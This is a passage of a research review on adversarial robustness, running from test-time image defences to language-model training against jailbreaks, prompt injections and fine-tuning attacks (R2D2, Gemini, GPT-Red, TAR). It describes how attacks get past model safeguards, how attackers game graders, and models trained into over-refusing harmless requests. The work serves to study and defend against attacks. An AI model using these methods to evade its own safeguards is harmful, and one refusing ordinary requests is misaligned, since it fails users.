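In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) optimised the training images instead of the model, aiming for a dataset on which ordinary training would produce a robust network. They used kernel regression, which predicts a new image's label from its similarity to each training image. Its predictions have an explicit formula, which also describes certain infinitely wide networks. With this formula, a program can compute how the loss on new images depends on every training pixel. In each round, the program attacked a batch of images with PGD and then adjusted the training images to lower the loss on the attacked batch.

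The outer gradient passed through the fitting of the model, so it accounted for how a model would respond to new training data, but it could not account for the attacker's response in the same way. The algorithm takes sign steps and then computes the gradient at the attacked images, and Tsilivis and colleagues do not report differentiating through the attack. Even if their program did so, the sign steps would have made that part of the gradient zero almost everywhere.

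Training on the optimised CIFAR-10 images still produced a network that resisted PGD without being robust. A simple convolutional network trained on them reached 67.0% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack, while the same network with adversarial training reached 31.5% and 26.2%. When the attacks were run separately, the first network kept 66.3% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy but none under PGD on the targeted form of DLR, which suggests that overconfidence was the cause. The kernel model's average gradient also shrank as the data were optimised.

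Changing the attacker's loss did not fix the method. When Tsilivis and colleagues used the DLR loss inside the optimisation, the simple network still scored 64.9% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

The researchers may have added to the illusion by choosing each network's learning rate and stopping point based on its accuracy under the type of attack that turned out to be misleading. On the optimised images, robust accuracy began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. Further training at that stage mostly makes a network more confident.

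They then tested an older dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 as evidence that robust features in the data are enough to produce a robust model. The simple network trained on a version of it scored 52.9% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Nobody had optimised those images against an attack on the new network, so masking again appeared without an attack to exploit.

### When the defence moves last

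Some defences respond after the attacker has acted, for example by cleaning each incoming image with an optimisation or by updating the model's parameters on the images they receive. The attacker now commits first, which makes it the leader in a Stackelberg game, and a good attacker works out the defender's reply in advance.

Write u for the attacker's input and Γ(u) for the parameters that the defence adopts after seeing it. The slope of the loss that the attacker wants to raise has the same two parts as the training gradient, with the roles exchanged:

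$$\frac{d}{du}L\big(\Gamma(u),u\big) = \nabla_u L + \Big(\frac{d\Gamma}{du}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L$$

An attacker who targets the model as it was before the update uses only the first part. For example, let the loss be (u − θ)², where θ starts at 0 and the attacker chooses u between −1 and 1. The defence then updates θ to u². An attacker who ignores the update has no reason to prefer u = 1 or u = −1, since the loss is 1 at both. After the update, θ is 1 in both cases, but the loss is 0 at u = 1 and 4 at u = −1, so an attacker who simulates the update chooses u = −1.

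If the defender could find the parameters that minimise the attacker's loss exactly, the second part would vanish by the envelope theorem. But a deployed model does not have the correct labels, so it has to minimise something else, such as its own uncertainty. Whether the attacker anticipates the defence can then make a large difference.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests defences that retrain on the images they receive against an attacker who anticipates the retraining. The attacker runs the defender's update on its own copy of the model, attacks the result, runs the update again on the new attack images, and repeats. Attacking only the latest copy often fails, because the defence will retrain on the new images and produce another model. A stronger version of the attack looks for images that fool all the copies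 so far. The attacker knows the update procedure but not the random numbers the defender will use.

The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each kind of attack, at a budget of 8/255. RMC retrains the model on stored examples that resemble the incoming image. DENT adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions more certain. Domain-adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues tried as a defence themselves, trains a new network on the labelled training data and the unlabelled incoming images.

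| Defence | Original model without updates | Attack ignores the update | Attack simulates the latest update | Attack covers several updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained model | 44.3% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, one of seven robust models | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.0% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
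| Fresh adversarial training for each batch | 45.3% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

For RMC and domain-adversarial training, nearly all the apparent robustness came from testing against an attacker who did not anticipate the defence. RMC even made the adversarially trained model worse.

DENT failed for a different reason. Its accuracy was 78.8% when AutoAttack was run directly on the updating model, but 59.5% under an attack on the original model that aimed for confident mistakes and didn't simulate the update. DENT's advantage over the same model without updates was under three points on all seven models. The true advantage may be even smaller, because the attacks that set DENT's score may have been weaker than the AutoAttack test of the original models. All these tests fed images to the defence in their natural order. Chen and colleagues broke DENT completely when the attacker could choose which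 images arrived together.

The exception is the defence in the last row, which trains a new network from scratch, with fresh random numbers, after the attacker has submitted the images. The attacker trained ten networks by the same recipe and looked for images that would fool them all, but accuracy stayed almost nine points above that of a fixed network. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.3%. Much of the benefit probably comes from keeping the parameters secret, since the attacker can only transfer images from similar networks. A stronger transfer attack could reduce this benefit, and adversarially training a new network for every batch would be too slow for most uses.

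### Nine defences under a second test

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) came to similar conclusions in a broader study, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They attacked nine published defences that optimise something for each input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for the correction of activations. The last column gives the time per prediction relative to the same classifier without the defence.

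| What the defence does with each input | Earlier test | New test | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects activations inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
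| Alters the image until two varied copies get similar predictions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step towards images that a second network rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Takes several such steps | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure learned from comparing images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

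Five of the defences were added to classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust. None of the five improved the classifier, and four made it worse. The other four defences raised accuracy, but only the generative model raised it by more than six points. Its accuracy was still far below that of good adversarial training, and it needed 176 times the computation per prediction.

The defence that raises confidence in the first answer could never have helped, because it moves the image further into the class the model has already chosen. Much like a low temperature, it leaves the model's decisions unchanged. An attack that uses only the final answer gave 66.6% both with and without the defence.

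One error in the earlier tests came from reusing AutoAttack's output. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original image by default. Someone who builds attacks on a robust classifier and then feeds them to the updated one therefore tests mostly clean images. With this error, the defence based on a differential equation scored 60.9% accuracy, seven points above the classifier alone. When Croce and colleagues kept the most harmful image from each search, whether or not the attack succeeded, the defence scored 52.2%, almost two points below the classifier alone.

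They recommend starting with attacks transferred from the unmodified classifier and attacks that need no gradients. The next step is to attack the whole defence with strong gradient methods, using substitute or averaged gradients where the ordinary ones fail. The last step is an attack built for the particular defence. It should do more damage than the general attacks, and if it does less, the tester has probably built it badly. Two of the nine papers reported adaptive attacks that were no stronger than the general ones.

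Croce and colleagues do not consider the idea refuted, and suggest that a defence might be worthwhile if it adds more computation for the attacker than for the defender. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) pursues that aim. Such a defence could deter attackers with limited resources, but it does not lower the worst-case loss.

Testing has improved since then. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) counts an image as robust only if nine attacks all fail on it. *ATAC* (2025) presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, along with two attacks designed against that defence that have access to every part of the method.

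Another defence for CLIP, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), flags suspicious images by their response to a built-in probe. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 39.6% when the attack ignored the probe and 27.2% when the attack also tried to avoid detection by it, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model under the same attack. When the attack put more weight on avoiding detection, and so less on causing errors, accuracy rose to 34.7%. A better balance between the two aims might therefore lower accuracy below 27.2%.

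*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) claims robustness only against attack images built on a separate network. It describes attackers who fully adapt to the defence as an open challenge.

Updating on incoming data can also create a weakness that a fixed model does not have. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attackers who control some of the images in a batch and use them to change the model's answers on other people's images. The attackers can do this without seeing or altering those images, because the shared update also affects the model's answers for other users.

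## Language models trained against automated attackers

Chatbots and agents face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model answers it despite its safety training. In a prompt injection, the attacker uses text to try to override instructions that the model should follow. The injection is indirect when someone hides it in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for another person. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

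Text has no natural equivalent of the budget ε. A harmful request can be phrased in too many ways to search them all, so trainers choose a narrower set of attacks, such as small shifts in the model's internal representations, short strings of added tokens, or prompts written by another language model. That choice determines how the model being trained could weaken the attack and which attacks the training never covers.

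### Shifting embeddings and hidden states

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) alter the embeddings of a harmful request but not its text. The attack takes ten steps to make a chosen harmful answer more likely, each using only the signs of the gradient. Training then makes a refusal more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, at the altered embeddings. Because the steps use only signs, the reaction term is zero almost everywhere, as in ordinary PGD training.

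Xhonneux and colleagues limit the attack's changes to 5% to 10% of the average size of the model's embeddings. If the limit ignored this scale, the model could enlarge its embeddings until the attack hardly mattered, as Goodfellow and colleagues saw networks do with their hidden-layer activations. Xhonneux and colleagues also train only small additions to the model's linear layers, which normally leaves the embeddings unchanged.

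*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the hidden states deeper inside the network. Its PGD attack changes four layers at once, with a separate limit on the length of each change, and steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. Attacks with this kind of limit usually step along the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the customary stop-gradient changes the training gradient here, leaving only the direct term.

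The direct term can still reward larger hidden states. In most current language models, each block rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so enlarging the whole hidden state leaves the outputs on ordinary text unchanged but shrinks the effect of a perturbation of fixed length. Sheshadri and colleagues penalise some of their models for changing their outputs on harmless text, but such a penalty would not discourage this, because the outputs stay the same. Limiting the perturbation's length to a fraction of the current hidden state's length would remove the incentive.

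Attacks made of text give an independent check, since larger hidden states do not protect a model from different words. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, against several text attacks that training had not used:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-state attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
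| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The first two attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain why they failed more often. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% with refusal training alone to 61.3%.

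Xhonneux and colleagues found similar gains in five open models. When they fine-tuned one of them in the same way but without the attack, it became no more robust, so the gains came from the perturbations. Training with a single attack step gave about as much robustness as training with ten, but left the model slightly less useful. This is surprising given the collapses seen in one-step training on images, though fine-tuning is much shorter and changes far less of the network.

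They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first as a proxy for the second because it takes less compute to measure. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models. The proxy would also be risky for models trained against embedding attacks, because that training could improve the loss under embedding attacks without improving the loss under GCG to the same degree.

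Later methods combine the two kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to embedding attacks and takes about as long to train as using embedding attacks alone. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks, using an attention model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

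### Searching for harmful tokens

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also introduced a training method called R2D2. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens to a request and searches, guided by the model's gradients, for tokens that make a target answer most likely. As with other token searches, the training gradient includes only the direct term, which treats the attack as fixed.

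GCG takes about 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with seven billion parameters, which is too slow to build new attacks from scratch for every batch. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. At each update, it picks eight of them, improves them with five more search steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

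The pool also makes the attack harder for the model to exploit. If the model finds a way to thwart five search steps, the same attack comes back later and continues from where it stopped. But the search is still much shorter than a standard GCG attack, which takes 500 steps. Over the 500 updates, an attack gets about 22 turns on average, or 111 search steps, and restarts break these into shorter runs.

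R2D2 has another possible weakness. GCG targets one fixed answer for each request, and part of R2D2's training loss lowers the probability of that exact answer. A model could reduce this part of the loss by avoiding the answer's wording while still complying with the request in different wording. A second loss term counters this by training the model to refuse.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Llama 2, the next most robust models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model writes fluent prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for PAIR against the R2D2 model and 10% against a similar model trained with their embedding attack. They used only 40 requests, but the difference is large. Their method also took about 3 seconds per update, while R2D2 took 26 minutes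 on the same hardware.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request defeats every jailbreak. Blanket refusal differs from gaming the attack because it also lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the loss counts only harmful answers. But it also turns away people with harmless requests, so trainers add a term to the objective to prevent this. R2D2 mixes in ordinary instruction-following data. Xhonneux and colleagues do the same in one of their methods, and in the other they penalise the model for moving away from its original answers.

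These guards protect only the kinds of harmless request they cover. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused the request "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to treat a command as a sign of harm. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased as polite questions. As in label leaking, the model relied on a clue to the right response that was unrelated to the content. Common tests of usefulness missed the problem because they leave out the chat formatting, and the model refused far less often without it.

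Latent adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their version of Llama 3 8B answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote for them in the style of their harmful ones. Both results may be right, since the models and requests differed. The gap still suggests that a developer should measure refusals on several sets of harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous.

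### Training on attacks collected in advance

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injections. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the team generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to invented private data. They then used three automated search methods to look for injections that made the model leak the data, and a fourth method to produce many thousands more from the results. For each successful injection, the team generated a response that ignored it and completed the user's task. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also applied reinforcement learning.

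The injections in the fine-tuning stage are fixed text, so there is no reaction term and the learner cannot weaken them. The team then reran its search methods on the finished model, whose training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a language model refines prompts) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
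| Actor Critic (reinforcement learning) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Adversarial training may not account for the whole change, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0. According to the report, greater capability may have made the natural-language attacks harder to stop.

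The team also replayed 1,799 prompts with injections built against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on the new model. But TAP, when allowed to adapt, still succeeded against the new model 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, so the replay test alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so most of this protection came from the warning, not the training.

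Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method they expected to work best. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack contest. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand because an automatic judge can be fooled. Success rates exceeded 90% for most defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

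Three of the 12 defences had trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time under the adaptive search. Circuit Breakers failed on every test request, and StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training that optimises the attack inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Their evidence that such training produces robustness comes from image classifiers.

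One of their own cases shows that including the attack in training is not enough. Data Sentinel detects injections with a model fine-tuned on a minimax objective to make it sensitive to adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time with injections that redefined the target model's task instead of openly replacing it.

### Attackers that learn

A language model can also learn to attack through reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the defender gives a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a simple request as an attack, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes, and a separate classifier judges the result.

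Sharing the parameters makes the reaction term easy to see. Let π be the model, y_A the attack it writes, y_D its answer and R_D the defender's reward. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_D\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_A)\big]}_{\text{reaction term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_D\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_D\mid y_A)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

If the model were trained on this sum, the reaction term would teach it to write weak attacks that it can easily resist. A stop-gradient would remove that term. Self-RedTeam goes further by replacing R_D in that term with the attacker's reward. This reward is the negative of the defender's reward, apart from some terms for format and faithfulness. The same parameters then learn to both attack and defend well.

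Half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them, so a defender that refuses everything loses on half of the requests. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original request. Otherwise it could win by replacing a harmless request with a harmful one, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against any prompt. Refusing always earns at least zero, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker would already be using it. The proof is sound, but it covers only the average response to each prompt, and a response counts as safe if the classifier rates it safe. Real training also stops well short of equilibrium.

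They compared self-play with training on fixed attacks, using Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HarmBench with adversarial prompts | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
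| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack tests without noticeably increasing refusals. Attackers that adapt to the model were harder to stop. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but a multi-turn attack's success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play trains on single exchanges, which may explain the difference.

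Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that one set of parameters should not have to learn two opposing goals, so they use separate models for the attacker and defender. They first train the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, then train the two models in alternation, keeping one frozen while the other learns. While the defender learns, the frozen attacker's prompts do not depend on the defender's parameters, so the reaction term is zero. They also found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. Safety training might therefore directly weaken the attacker in a shared model, which is another reason to use separate ones.

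An attacker with its own parameters can still stop learning if the defender gets too far ahead. Wen and colleagues use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If every attempt in a group fails equally, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one in 1,000 of its prompts would work and it tried eight at a time, about 99% of groups would contain no success. The attacker would rarely improve and the defender would look safe in training, although an attacker that kept trying could still get through. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker on a curriculum before the contest begins, so that the defender does not dominate.

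### Self-play at a large laboratory

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. ITPro reported that OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI started from its GPT-5.5 model and trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. OpenAI uses the attacker only internally. The attacker may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files that the defender will read, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The defender earns its reward for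 both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't earn that reward by stopping work.

The defender could have learned to game the attacker through its replies to the test drafts, like the model in the earlier example that learns to answer probing messages vaguely. But the training loop discards those replies and updates the defender only on its response to the final attack. This works much like a stop-gradient, because the defender gets no credit for misleading the attacker during the tests.

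In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker were the most robust to direct injections held out from training. An attacker that faced only one defender often converged on a narrow set of attacks, so GPT-Red trained against many defenders, including past production models.

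OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the kind of attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections.

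GPT-5.6 had stronger results in scenarios from a public contest held in 2025. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts, even though it could test its drafts on the model, and none of the attacks that people had written for the contest worked. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise its style. The human attacks were independent of GPT-Red but written for older models, and Gemini 2.5 also did well against old attacks and much worse against new ones. The best remaining test would be to have skilled outsiders adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

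### Gaming the attacker or failing to generalise

A new attack may succeed against a trained model for either of two reasons. The model may have made its training attacker worse at finding the kind of weakness it was looking for, in which case training needs an attacker that is harder to mislead. Or the attacker may have worked properly, but the model became robust only to that kind of attack, in which case training needs more varied attacks.

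When a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks later fails, the failure belongs to the second explanation, because the model cannot change attacks that were already written. MetaSecAlign is one example. Another is the version of Qwen2.5 that Liu and colleagues trained on fixed attacks, which became almost perfectly harmless in training but did worse than the self-play version on most outside tests. The second explanation also fits the gap in TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 between the email tool and the calendar tool, where the attack was the same and only the tool was new.

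R2D2 trained against a live attacker, so its weakness to PAIR could mean either that the model learned to weaken that attacker or that its robustness doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack. *HarmBench* also tested it with GCG attacks built on other models, which R2D2 training could not have weakened. It was the most robust model tested against these too. Its resistance to strings of added tokens therefore looks real, and its weakness to PAIR looks like a failure to generalise to fluent prompts.

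Beam Search's failure against Gemini 2.5 is harder to classify. An injection can be any text, so Beam Search could in principle have found the injections that TAP found. Something about the new model makes that search ineffective even though harmful inputs remain. The report describes a similar effect in Gemini 2.0 with added defences such as warnings and filters. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks built on the undefended model did better than attacks built on the defended one. The report suggests that something related to gradient masking may be the cause. Most of those defences involved no training against an attacker, so a search can fail in this way even if the model hasn't learned to cause it.

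The most direct evidence on learned attackers comes from *GPT-Red*. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender during training and set them against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every copy of the defender, including the early ones. But in the ImageNet experiment of *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacks built on the trained network had become weaker even against another network. If the defenders in *GPT-Red* had been winning by making the attacker weaker, later attackers should have done worse against early defenders.

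The attackers, however, clearly did game their rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it kept the original intent of the request only about 60% of the time. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, attackers exploited badly written rules. One rule banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked the defender to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. This error makes the defender look less safe than it is, and training on it could teach the defender to refuse reasonable requests. Wallace and colleagues use automatic checks to reject invalid attacks and give them no reward.

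There is no comparable evidence of a language model learning to mislead its attacker, but most of these experiments could not have revealed it. A suitable experiment would train two defenders against an attacker that sends probing messages before its final attack. One defender would receive credit for how its replies to the probes affect the final attack, and the other would not. If the first did better than the second against the attacker it trained with, but no better against other attackers, it would have learned to exploit its own attacker's reactions.

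## Safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can continue the training. A short fine-tuning run on harmful answers usually removes a model's refusals, even if the model resists jailbreaks well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked with prompts. Jailbreaks from a fixed test set succeeded 1.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.8% of the time after it. Without Circuit Breakers, the figures were 14.7% and 72.5%.

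Before releasing a model, a defender can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and train the weights to resist it. The attack is then a whole training run, which changes the model's parameters instead of its input. The attacker's budget is the amount of fine-tuning, usually counted in steps.

### A training run inside a training run

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that it stays useful for its intended task but adapts badly to a harmful one. They tested the idea on a small language model of the BERT type, which was supposed to classify people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. Each update works like this:

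1. The program copies the current weights.
2. In the inner loop, it fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a number of steps, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how well the fine-tuned copy performs the harmful task.
4. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, and also trains them on the intended task. It then discards the copy.

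Henderson and colleagues simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning and tested the result against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

Henderson and colleagues also found that the model could satisfy the outer loss without becoming safer. With two classes, a model can make the attacker's loss very high by confidently giving the wrong answer every time. But the model still contains all the information needed for the task, and an attacker can recover it by swapping the two labels. They added a calibration step to remove this solution.

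### Whether the gradient passes through the simulated steps

Simulated fine-tuning changes the weights θ by a total of a(θ), which gives the fine-tuned weights θ′ = θ + a(θ). The direct term is the gradient of the outer loss F at θ′, and the reaction term comes from how a(θ) changes with θ.

Henderson and colleagues used *higher*, a software library that makes training loops differentiable, so their outer gradient presumably included both terms. Unrolling 16 steps is practical for a small model.

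Tamirisa and colleagues kept only the direct term. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates 64 attack steps on a model with eight billion parameters, and they note that differentiating through the attack may not be feasible, so TAR computes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it unchanged to the starting weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) write out this approximation in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It amounts to a stop-gradient on a(θ). Meta-learning researchers often use the same shortcut to train starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks.

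Besides removing the model's chance to game the attacker, the shortcut discards information about how much of a shift in the starting weights survives fine-tuning. It treats a(θ) as fixed, which assumes that the whole shift survives. Suppose the attacker's loss has curvature h in some direction and the attacker takes gradient steps of size η. Each step then multiplies a shift in that direction by 1 − ηh. After 64 steps, about 0.1% of the shift is left if ηh is 0.1, and about 94% is left if ηh is 0.001. The reaction term accounts for this shrinkage. Without it, training puts too much effort into changes that the attacker will quickly undo.

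Danskin's theorem does not justify the omission either, because a fine-tuning run of 64 steps rarely reaches an optimum, and in TAR the attacker and the defender optimise different losses.

### TAR's choice of outer loss

TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, it trains the model so that its hidden states on hazardous texts resemble random vectors while its predictions on other texts stay accurate. This safeguard does not need to survive fine-tuning yet, because a second stage of 750 outer updates trains it to do so. For biosecurity, that stage uses six simulated attackers that differ in their data and learning rates.

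Running a separate attack for every update and every attack length would take too much computation. TAR instead treats the intermediate points of one 64-step run as the ends of shorter attacks, and computes the outer loss at some of them, such as every fourth step. It adds up the gradients from these points and combines the sum with a gradient that preserves the model's general abilities.

The obvious outer loss is the negative of the attacker's loss, which Henderson and colleagues used. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy on hazardous text, so the defender tries to keep it high. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge. Even when they capped it, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low.

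They wanted to keep the attacker's loss high for the whole run, not just at the start. So they changed the defender's goal to high entropy, which means the fine-tuned copy should spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its run.

Tamirisa and colleagues justify the choice mainly by its results, but there is also a plausible reason why it works better. A model can have a high cross-entropy because it confidently predicts the wrong token, as in the label-swapping case, and a few corrections may then be enough to fix it. A model with high entropy doesn't confidently predict any token. If Llama 3 gives all of its 128,256 tokens equal probability, for example, its cross-entropy is 11.76 whichever token is correct, and its output contains no information about the answer. The information may still be present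 deeper in the network, but neither loss measures that.

### Results against longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other models. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, about eight times as long as those simulated in training. They compared TAR with LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge.

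| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | LLMU after attacks | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the benefit comes from the simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, the biosecurity score after attacks was 61.6%. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to Llama 3, capping the cross-entropy. The resulting model scored 50.6% after attacks and kept less general knowledge than TAR (49.1%).

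Resistance also lasted well beyond the length of the simulated attack. In one 1,000-step attack on the TAR model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas the same attack overcame LLMU in under 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, models trained against longer attacks resisted for longer.

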